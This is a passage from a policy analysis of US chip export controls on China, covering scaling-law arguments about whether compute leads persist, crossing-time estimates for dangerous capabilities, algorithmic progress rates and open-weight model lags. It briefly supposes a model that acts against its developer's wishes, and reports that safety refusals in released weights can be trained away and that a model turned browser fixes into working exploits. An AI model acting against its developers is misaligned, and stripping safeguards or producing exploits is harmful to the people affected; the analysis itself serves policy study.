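Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry and cost American companies a large market. Rhodium Group attributes this view to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among others, who would rather keep China dependent on American compute. Nvidia has a lot at stake, since China reportedly imported around a million chips in 2024 that the company had slowed down to comply with the rules. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions.

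Software provides some of the best evidence for the objection. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, so it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks controls could help Huawei overcome this weakness because they push more developers onto Ascend chips. Those developers find faults, and Huawei can then improve its software and its next designs. Nvidia built much of its advantage in the same way.

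Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted self-sufficiency long before them. Beijing set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and included chips in its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. AI Frontiers dates the current escalation of US controls to 2018. It argues that without them, SMIC would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2019, probably bought many more, and become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after Taiwan's TSMC. Instead, as of mid-2025, Huawei had obtained more chips from TSMC, through a shell company that illegally ordered over two million, than from Chinese factories. Its only announced sale of AI chips for a foreign data centre had been 3,000 for Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted that announcement.

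The reply is convincing for chipmaking tools, because wanting to make chips is little use without the machines. For chips, it depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or parts. In 2026 it is short of memory, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can, so more American chips would mostly add to China's compute and take few sales from Huawei. That could change towards the end of the decade, when Chinese memory is more plentiful and a protected home market would be worth more to Huawei. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and wants the government to pair them with sustained investment in innovation at home.

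### Efficiency gains and a leader that slows down

When DeepSeek released its cheaply trained models, Epoch AI argued that efficiency gains usually raise spending on compute. Because of the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model, which makes larger training runs a more attractive investment. Cheaper AI services also attract customers, particularly where they can replace human labour. Over the previous decade, algorithms had improved rapidly while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. Many commentators instead expected developers to buy fewer chips, in which case the gap between the frontier and old hardware would have stopped growing.

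Only some efficiency gains give the leaders a reason to spend more. DeepSeek's main improvements to V3 do, because they should also help at the largest scales. Distillation mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper, so it helps followers and adds little to the benefit of a larger training run.

Spending could also level off, as it did for ordinary computers. The share of national income that Americans spent on computing grew until about 2000, when it reached roughly 1 per cent, and then fell even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI expects the same for AI if the technology stalls at the level of chatbots, because buyers who already have what they want will use greater efficiency to cut costs. But Epoch AI expects spending to keep rising for a long time if AI can take over much of human work.

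Chip supply may slow the leading labs even if demand does not. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of it. Once they hold most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows, and the industry's investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

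A slowdown would weaken the frontier-relative goal in two ways. First, China's existing chips would keep their value for longer. If American compute grew only 1.3-fold a year and China still received 4 per cent as much new compute, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would reach 12 after three years, compared with 22 at the faster rate. Second, Chinese production would have a chance to catch up, because China would keep building the memory plants and tools it depends on. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for China, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If Nvidia's production stayed at its 2028 level until then, it would be about seven times Huawei's, down from a projected hundred times in 2028.

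The leader might also slow down on purpose to make its models safer. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others argue for tighter controls partly because they think the United States can slow its own development only if China slows down too.

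## When a lead in computing power remains a lead in capability

Chip controls limit a rival's computing power, but a government that wants to stay ahead cares about what the rival's models can do. If each extra operation improves a model by less than the one before, the rival's models could catch up with the leader's even as the leader's advantage in compute grew every year. Whether they catch up depends largely on how one measures capability, because the gap eventually closes on measures with a maximum score but not on most others.

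### The meek models argument

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers who each start with $1,000 to spend on a training run. One keeps to that budget, and its models are the "meek" ones of the title. The other increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year), so effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for the second.

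The comparison uses the scaling law for a model's error at predicting text, known as its loss, with C for effective compute:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 ÷ C^0.155

The 1.7 stands for unpredictability in human writing that no model can remove. The rest is avoidable, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of what remains. With a starting point of 10²⁰ operations, the formula gives these values:

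| | Start | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | 1 | 45 | 580 | 340,000 | 110 billion |
| Follower's avoidable loss | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| Leader's avoidable loss | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.012 |

The gap widens for a little over three years and then closes, even though the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing. By year ten, the leader has removed almost all of its avoidable loss, while the follower is still improving.

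The date of the widest gap depends on the two growth rates and on the exponent, here 0.155:

years to widest gap = ln(ln *b* ÷ ln *a*) ÷ (exponent × ln(*b* ÷ *a*))

In the frozen-chip example, the leader's effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year (*b*) and the follower's 3-fold (*a*), so the gap in loss would peak after about 4.3 years. This timing is uncertain. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap between their two developers peaks after about ten years.

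Loss is only a stand-in for capability. Gundlach and colleagues also model scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and find that the gap again opens and then closes. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. On a harder version of the exam, the best cheap models rapidly closed in on the best models at any price. But when they grouped models by size, a rough guide to training compute, the gap was steady or growing. They also doubt that the argument holds for models that learn by trial and error or from artificial data, because these models can learn skills that human writing doesn't contain.

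### Which measures converge

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, extend the argument from loss to other measures of performance. They treat a measure as a curve, P(C), that gives the score a model reaches with effective compute C. The curve must be smooth and must never fall as compute rises. A measure is "meek" if the gap between leader and follower vanishes in the long run:

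P(*bᵗ*C₀) − P(*aᵗ*C₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

This must hold for every starting point C₀ and every pair of growth factors with *b* > *a* > 1. Any other measure is "mighty". On a mighty measure, the gap may grow without limit or settle at a constant size.

The first theorem is that every bounded measure is meek. Both developers' effective compute grows without limit, so both scores rise towards the same ceiling. The leader gets close to it sooner, but the gap between the two scores then shrinks towards zero. Exam marks and success rates are therefore meek, whatever the subject. Loss with its sign reversed is also meek, because loss cannot fall below its floor.

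An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows extremely slowly. The dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. For measures whose growth is regular enough, the gap closes if and only if

P(C) ÷ log log C → 0 as C → ∞

The frozen-chip example shows why two logarithms are needed. After *t* years, the logarithm of effective compute is *t* × log 7.5 for the leader and *t* × log 3 for the rival. If a score rises in step with the logarithm of compute, the gap widens by log 2.5 every year. But the ratio of the two logarithms stays at 1.83, so taking logarithms again gives a constant difference of about 0.61. The gap therefore stays fixed if the score rises in step with log log C, and closes if the score rises more slowly, for example as the square root of log log C.

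Few useful measures rise as slowly as log log C, which increases by only 0.69 when C goes from 10²⁵ operations to 10⁵⁰. In practice, then, the main question about a measure is whether it has a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues also prove that the classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although convergence then takes longer.

### Error rates and the length of tasks

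A bounded measure and an unbounded one can describe the same models. When errors are rare, a model's error rate on a test is roughly proportional to its avoidable loss. Fogelson and colleagues therefore calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute (2 raised to the power 1 ÷ 0.154). If one developer has a hundredfold lead in effective compute over another, its error rate is roughly half the other's at every date.

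Suppose the follower fails 20 per cent of the time and the leader 10 per cent. Years later, when both have about three million times as much effective compute, the follower fails 2 per cent of the time and the leader 1 per cent. The gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to one.

Suppose these are the failure rates for each step of a longer job, which a single mistake ruins. When errors are rare, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing is about 0.69 divided by its error rate. The table gives rounded values from the exact formula.

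| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's error rate per step | 20% | 2% |
| Leader's error rate per step | 10% | 1% |
| Gap in error rate | 10 points | 1 point |
| Steps the follower can complete | 3 | 34 |
| Steps the leader can complete | 7 | 69 |
| Gap in steps | 3 | 35 |

The leader's advantage in compute stays the same, but one gap has shrunk tenfold and the other has grown tenfold. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so the best model's advantage matters less and less. The other wants to give the agent the longest possible job, and keeps benefiting from a model trained with more compute.

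The figure of 90 depends heavily on the exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093, measured in small experiments with different data. With that exponent, halving the error rate would take about 1,700 times the compute, and a hundredfold lead would cut errors by only a third. The error gap would still close and the step gap would still grow.

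Measurements of real software work show the same pattern. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records how long people take to do a set of software tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues start from a METR trend in which this length doubles every seven months. They add an imaginary follower that was level with the frontier when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and has since moved along the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. Their constants give the following results, which are an illustration and not a forecast:

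| | March 2025 | March 2027 | March 2029 | March 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's success on one-hour tasks | 51% | 89% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Follower's success on one-hour tasks | 29% | 56% | 80% | 92% |
| Gap in success | 22 points | 33 points | 19 points | 7 points |
| Leader's task length at even odds | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 120 hours | 1,300 hours |
| Follower's task length at even odds | 0.4 hours | 1.3 hours | 5 hours | 18 hours |

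The gap in success peaks later and higher for longer tasks. It peaks at about 10 points for four-minute tasks in early 2025 and at 47 points for four-hour tasks in early 2028. A government that cares mainly about the next few years could therefore see its lead grow even on a bounded measure, and the gap on difficult tasks may not close until after that period.

A lag in time behaves differently from either score. It grows by 0.45 years every year, so by March 2031 the follower reaches each level of capability about 3.6 years after the leader. A government whose goal is a lag in time would count this as a success. But the follower would by then succeed at one-hour tasks 92 per cent of the time, so the longer lag would give the leader little advantage on them.

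Task length is also an imperfect unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A tenfold lead in task length can therefore be a small or a large lead in difficulty.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which developers need compute both to train AI and to discover better algorithms, and the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is proportional to the growth in compute. If compute grew only as fast as OpenAI projected, AI could reach month-long tasks at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend in task length implies. The experimental evidence for the model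 is limited, but if it is right, a rival with little new compute would fall steadily further behind in the length of work it could automate.

### Contests in which a small edge is enough

In some contests, only the order of the competitors matters, as when a government gives a whole contract to the bidder with the best model. Fogelson and colleagues call measures of success in such contests positional and leave them outside their theorems, because the result depends on both sides' performance. Even when two competitors' scores are converging on the same ceiling, the leader's score stays slightly higher, and in a pure winner-takes-all contest the leader collects the entire reward. Pilz and colleagues expect small advantages to bring disproportionate benefits in financial trading and in court.

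Efficiency gains that everyone shares do not weaken an advantage that depends only on ranking ahead of competitors. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) observe in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* that such gains leave the ranking of competitors unchanged, so they have no effect on a pure winner-takes-all market.

Chance makes real contests less one-sided. Suppose two systems play until one makes a mistake and loses. If the follower makes a mistake in 2 per cent of rounds and the leader in 1 per cent, the leader wins about two contests in three. If those rates fall to 0.02 and 0.01 per cent, the leader still wins about two in three. But if the contest stops after 100 rounds and counts as a draw when neither has made a mistake, about 97 per cent of contests end in draws at the lower rates. A small edge therefore matters only if the contest is long enough or hard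 enough to make mistakes likely.

Board games provide some evidence. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. A model with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games, and the results imply that a model with ten times as much would win about 95 per cent. The advantage disappeared once both models played perfectly, but each increase in board size raised the compute needed for perfect play sevenfold. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found that playing strength also rises predictably with compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

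How much extra compute helps also depends on the opponent. Any budget smartphone can now run a chess program that beats a world champion, so extra compute makes almost no difference against a human, but it can still decide a match between two programs.

### The number of copies

Two countries with equally good models can still run very different numbers of copies. In the frozen-chip example, the leader could run about 16 times as many copies as its rival after three years, and this advantage would keep growing as long as only the leader added chips.

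Using more inference on a single problem helps less. A developer can let a model attempt a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check, but the success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Fogelson and colleagues add that extra inference has so far brought sharply diminishing returns in the length of tasks that models can complete.

A rival can also make up for weaker training by using more compute at inference. In Jones's experiments, a model with a tenth of the training compute played equally well if it had about 15 times as much compute during the game. A country with few chips could do this only for a handful of important problems.

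The value of extra copies of a model depends on how easily the work can be divided. A search for flaws in a large body of software is easy to divide among thousands of copies, but a project in which each step depends on the last is not. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how economic returns grow when one side can run far more copies. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to keep an advantage from more or faster copies even after their models stop improving.

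### If the follower doesn't share in better algorithms

The theorems require the follower's effective compute to keep growing. A country cut off from new chips can get that growth only from better algorithms. If it stopped learning of improvements and made none itself, its scores would stop rising and a gap would remain even on a bounded measure. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that convergence would still occur if shared progress slowed without stopping completely, but it could take much longer.

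Pilz and colleagues cite OpenAI as an example of leading developers' growing secrecy. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Improvements now spread mainly when employees change jobs, when details leak, or when someone else makes the same discovery. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

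*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates the effect of such private knowledge by comparing 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared across the field raised effective compute 7.5-fold over that period. Differences between companies were larger. Microsoft got about 60 times as much performance-equivalent compute from each operation as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. These differences include the effects of better data and the use of other models as teachers, as well as secret algorithms.

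Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The best model from the last part of the period they studied used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best from the first part, and this increase outweighed the effect of any company's private methods. Methods mattered far more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest exam score fell 50-fold, with shared and private improvements contributing about equally. The study had to rely on rough outside estimates of compute for many proprietary models, and it excluded reasoning models. Its results still suggest that a rival short of chips will struggle to take the lead but can reach earlier levels of capability with little compute, and that secrecy would slow this catching up but not prevent it.

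Some improvements, like the transformer, also save more computing power in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that methods introduced between 2012 and 2023 cut the computing power needed by more than 3,000-fold at the scale of large 2023 training runs, but perhaps only 20-fold in runs a million times smaller. They extrapolated the larger figure from small experiments. A country that already has many chips would get most of the gains available at its current scale, but it could miss methods that only help in larger runs.

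AI systems that do AI research could widen the gap between what leaders and followers know. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI research by AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still thinks a shortage of compute could slow this process later, particularly if new algorithms only emerge in larger training runs.

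### Choosing a measure that reflects the stakes

A model can score close to the maximum on a test and still fall far short of the best possible performance at the job the test is meant to represent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of its employees. Two models may therefore have nearly equal test scores even though one is much more useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

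Limiting how often something happens doesn't necessarily limit its consequences. Fogelson and colleagues consider a model that sometimes acts against its developer's wishes. If the share of cases in which this happens halves every year, but the harm in each case triples every year as models become more capable, expected harm grows by half every year.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls restricting a rival's compute can sustain a lasting gap where the value of a capability keeps rising with performance, as it may for the length of work that AI can do unaided. Where a fixed level of performance is enough, the rival eventually reaches it, and the controls only delay this. Many dangerous uses may need only a fixed level of performance. For example, someone who wants to reproduce a known software attack needs a model that can do it reliably and gains little from a better one.

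## Keeping a fixed capability out of reach: why existing chips become enough

A chip control can keep an actor from training a dangerous model only while the actor has too little compute. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed every year, so a stock of chips that is too small today will eventually be large enough, even if it never grows. For an actor with a hundredth of the compute it needs, this takes about four years under the slowest common estimate of algorithmic progress and about one year under the fastest. Many actors won't have to wait that long, because another developer will release a model they can download.

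### The crossing time

Suppose that a dangerous model takes D operations to train with today's methods, that a restricted actor can put A operations into one training run, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the model takes D ÷ *gᵗ* operations. The actor can train it once that figure has fallen to A:

crossing time in years = ln(D ÷ A) ÷ ln *g*

If D is 10²⁶ and A is 10²⁴, the gap is a hundredfold. With threefold progress a year, the model takes 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three and 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four. It comes within the actor's reach about ten weeks after that. The table gives the crossing time for other gaps and rates.

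| Compute needed ÷ compute available | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap, even large errors in D change the answer by a limited amount. If officials think a dangerous model takes ten times as much compute as it really does, they expect the crossing 2.1 years too late when progress is threefold a year and seven months too late when it is sixtyfold. An error in the rate matters more. The formula also assumes that A stays constant, so the crossing comes sooner if the actor adds chips and later if it loses them.

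### How researchers estimate the rate

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the improvement in AI that extra training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists measure technology, which is to attribute the growth that extra inputs don't explain to better techniques.

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a formula relating error, model size, data and date to about 230 models released between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. The original margin of error ran from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two to six. Updated data, however, widened the margin to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

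The sixtyfold estimate comes from Scher (2025), *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Scher took twelve score levels on an index that averages ten tests and estimated how quickly the record-low training compute for reaching each one was falling. The rates ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Their median was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented levels was about sixtyfold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 200-fold.

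The two estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's scores also reflect post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Post-training improved greatly after 2023, but Scher's compute figures mostly leave out the operations used for it.

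They also measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, or how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance falls. Catch-up is usually faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from existing models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. For a fixed-capability goal, the catch-up rate applies once some developer has reached the capability. Until then, there is no such model to learn from, so the slower frontier rate applies.

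Much of the remaining spread in the estimates is noise. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to about 240-million-fold a year. Statistical models avoid such results but rely on stronger assumptions. One of Epoch AI's estimates assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, and Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI progress, argued that this could make the estimate up to nine times too high. Developers also tune newer models to popular tests, which inflates every estimate of progress based on test scores.

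The newest estimates still differ. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold, which is the personal view of its author, Anson Ho of Epoch AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from the same month, notes that three separate sources had arrived at three- to fourfold, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, looked at the price of running models of a given ability, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and other causes, it found a rate close to the 2.7-fold measured for pre-training.

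The rate may also depend on the capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether limits fitted to older models still held for newer ones. The limits held to within 2 per cent on four of six tests, but the limit in mathematics kept rising. If algorithms had improved tenfold a year at everything, newer models should have exceeded the old limits on all six.

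Tenfold a year is a reasonable central estimate for catching up with an existing capability, but a government using it could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Under Ho's personal range of twofold to fiftyfold a year, an actor would take between 14 months and six and a half years to close a hundredfold gap. Most of the data also predate the acceleration in AI research that METR measured in 2026.

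### A forecast from 2024

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), the CNAS report that described a thousandfold fall in training costs over five years, applied the 8.4-month halving time to GPT-4. It put the cost of the final training run at $50 million in 2022 and projected that an equally good model would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 by 2026. It also projected that actors cut off from better chips would trail the frontier by only two to three years.

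Costs fell at least that fast. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million GPU hours to train (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $5.6 million for a model clearly better than GPT-4. Scher's data suggest that the compute needed to roughly match GPT-4's score fell 8.6-fold a year, or about 150-fold by July 2025, to 1.4 × 10²³ operations. An H100 rented at the same price and running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, so the final training run would have cost about $200,000, somewhat ahead of Scharre's schedule. These estimates exclude failed experiments and the cost of any larger model used as a teacher.

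Most estimates so far put Chinese models less than a year behind, a shorter lag than the two to three years Scharre projected. But the projection assumed perfectly enforced controls and a restricted actor with no chips better than those of 2020. Chinese developers have bought, smuggled and rented much newer ones, so their progress doesn't show how a country with a frozen stock of chips would fare.

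Scharre also underestimated the pace at the frontier. The report used doubling times of ten months for training costs and 2.1 years for chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, doubling in under seven months, and that chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023.

### How soon others get frontier capabilities

Open-weight models are the quickest way for most actors to get a capability that first appeared at the frontier. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

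The lag is longer on some tests. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how well the model would perform for users.

Cyber capabilities have had the most scrutiny. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cyber capabilities when it was released, but significantly weaker than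 the best closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier in October 2026.

These lags are shorter than most of the crossing times in the table, partly because open-weight developers have large clusters of their own. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls the second figure speculative. For that 11-fold gap, the formula gives a crossing time of 2.2 years if progress is threefold a year, just over one year if it is tenfold, and seven months if it is sixtyfold. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's capability index, well within the margin of error. One pair of models is weak evidence, but the result fits the fast estimates of catch-up better than the slow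 ones.

Models that run on consumer hardware trail the frontier by somewhat more. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on one high-end gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the practical lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. One such card could not have trained these models in any reasonable time.

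### Improvements that work only in large training runs

The crossing-time formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Much of the evidence contradicts this. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save a larger proportion of compute in larger runs. Most of the other innovations they tested save the same proportion at any scale, but together these cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

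Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on small GPT-2-type models in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Together, three methods that help at any scale cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Methods that mainly help large models made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones tested. Josephson, who worked on the study, thinks methods of the second type may account for about 99 per cent of all historical gains.

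If that is right, an actor with a frozen stock of chips may never close a wide gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. If the best methods available at an actor's scale can reduce the compute needed by a factor of 20 in total, the actor can close a tenfold gap but not a hundredfold one.

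But the runs these studies call "large" are small by the standards of a government or a company. Gundlach and colleagues estimate their gains for runs of about 10²³ operations, which would cost roughly $140,000 at the rental price used above. According to Ho, their results imply 2.2-fold progress a year at that scale, so an actor would close a hundredfold gap in under six years. The Gundlach estimate also extrapolates from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations, five orders of magnitude smaller, and leaves out post-training.

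Real models have also improved without using more training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as GPT-3 but does far better on the MMLU exam. Ho thinks much of this kind of progress comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models.

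Small models that learn from stronger ones still depend on somebody's large training run. Export controls leave the leader free to train those stronger models, so followers will have them to learn from. This dependence would be a bigger obstacle if every country stopped large training runs, as some proposed treaties would require.

### Whether a shortage of chips slows research

Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a chip control might lower *g* as well as A. If progress slowed from threefold to twofold a year, the crossing time for a hundredfold gap would rise from 4.2 to 6.6 years.

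Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* suggests that only very tight limits would have such an effect. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The original transformer paper, for example, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations and a single machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the 36 needed negligible compute because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic and could be checked without a full training run.

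Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a worldwide cap on compute. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting each research group to eight H100 chips. Researchers short of chips would probably have designed experiments that needed less compute, in which case the caps would have blocked even fewer innovations.

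However, the published papers omit failed experiments and much of the later work needed to confirm that a method works at scale. Closed laboratories may rely on innovations that took far more compute to develop. The number of operations required is also rising about 2.5-fold a year. Josephson expects hardware controls to hinder the discovery of the methods that matter most, because researchers can't recognise those methods without experiments on dozens or hundreds of modern chips.

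This effect is even weaker for an export control, because researchers in the leading country keep their chips and continue to find better methods, and the restricted actor only has to learn about them. A chip shortage therefore reduces *g* substantially only if it affects most of the world's researchers or the leaders keep their methods secret.

### Data and skill

An actor with enough chips still needs suitable data and people who can run a large training job. If better data causes most of the measured progress, as Ho suspects, an actor without that data won't get the full benefit of that progress. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for training by trial and error. Scharre adds that older chips make the engineering harder, because a developer has to keep many more of them working together.

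These obstacles would probably stop a small criminal or terrorist group from training its own frontier-level model, even if it could afford the chips. They would hinder a state with established AI companies much less, because it has experienced engineers and can use existing models to write training data. It also knows that a capability is possible, which Scher lists as one reason catching up is faster than leading. A small group can avoid most of the difficulty by starting from a model whose weights are public.

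### After the weights are public

The crossing time applies to an actor that trains its own model. Once any developer releases the weights of a model with the dangerous capability, others can skip training, so a lack of training compute no longer keeps the capability from them. The value of A that matters most is therefore the compute of the best-equipped developer willing to release its models, not that of the group a government fears. As costs fall, more developers can afford to train any given model, so it becomes more likely that one of them will release it. Scharre gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer gave away after it cost $600,000 to train.

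Releasing a model's weights also removes the developer's control over how people use it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts, but someone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply with requests it would have refused. Scharre describes an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 that took 19 hours of training to make.

A government that still wanted to contain the capability would have to control inference, even on the small clusters able to run the model. According to Barnett, inspectors could look for forbidden uses, such as work on biological weapons, or verify that chips run only approved models. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to intervene if only a limited group had the weights, but not after thousands of people had downloaded them.

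The compute for a single harmful use can be very cheap. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that, for six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Limits on chips could restrict how many such attacks someone runs at once, but they could not prevent the first.

### Specialised biological models

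Some models may need so little compute that chip controls never put them out of reach. A biological model may learn only from protein sequences and structures, which is far less data than the large share of all public text that a language model learns from. Training AlphaFold took 10²⁰ operations, according to Sastry and colleagues, which one H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could do in about three days. The US government's 2023 executive order on AI set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which is still a thousand times what AlphaFold used.

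For a model of this size, A already exceeds D for almost anyone with a modern AI chip, so the crossing time is zero. AlphaFold is not a weapon, and a dangerous biological design tool might take more compute. But even a tool that needed a thousand times as much as AlphaFold would cost about $140,000 to train at the same rental price. Restricting the most hazardous biological data, or the laboratory materials needed to make what a model designs, would be more likely to help than restricting chips.

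## Delay: how much time chip denial can buy

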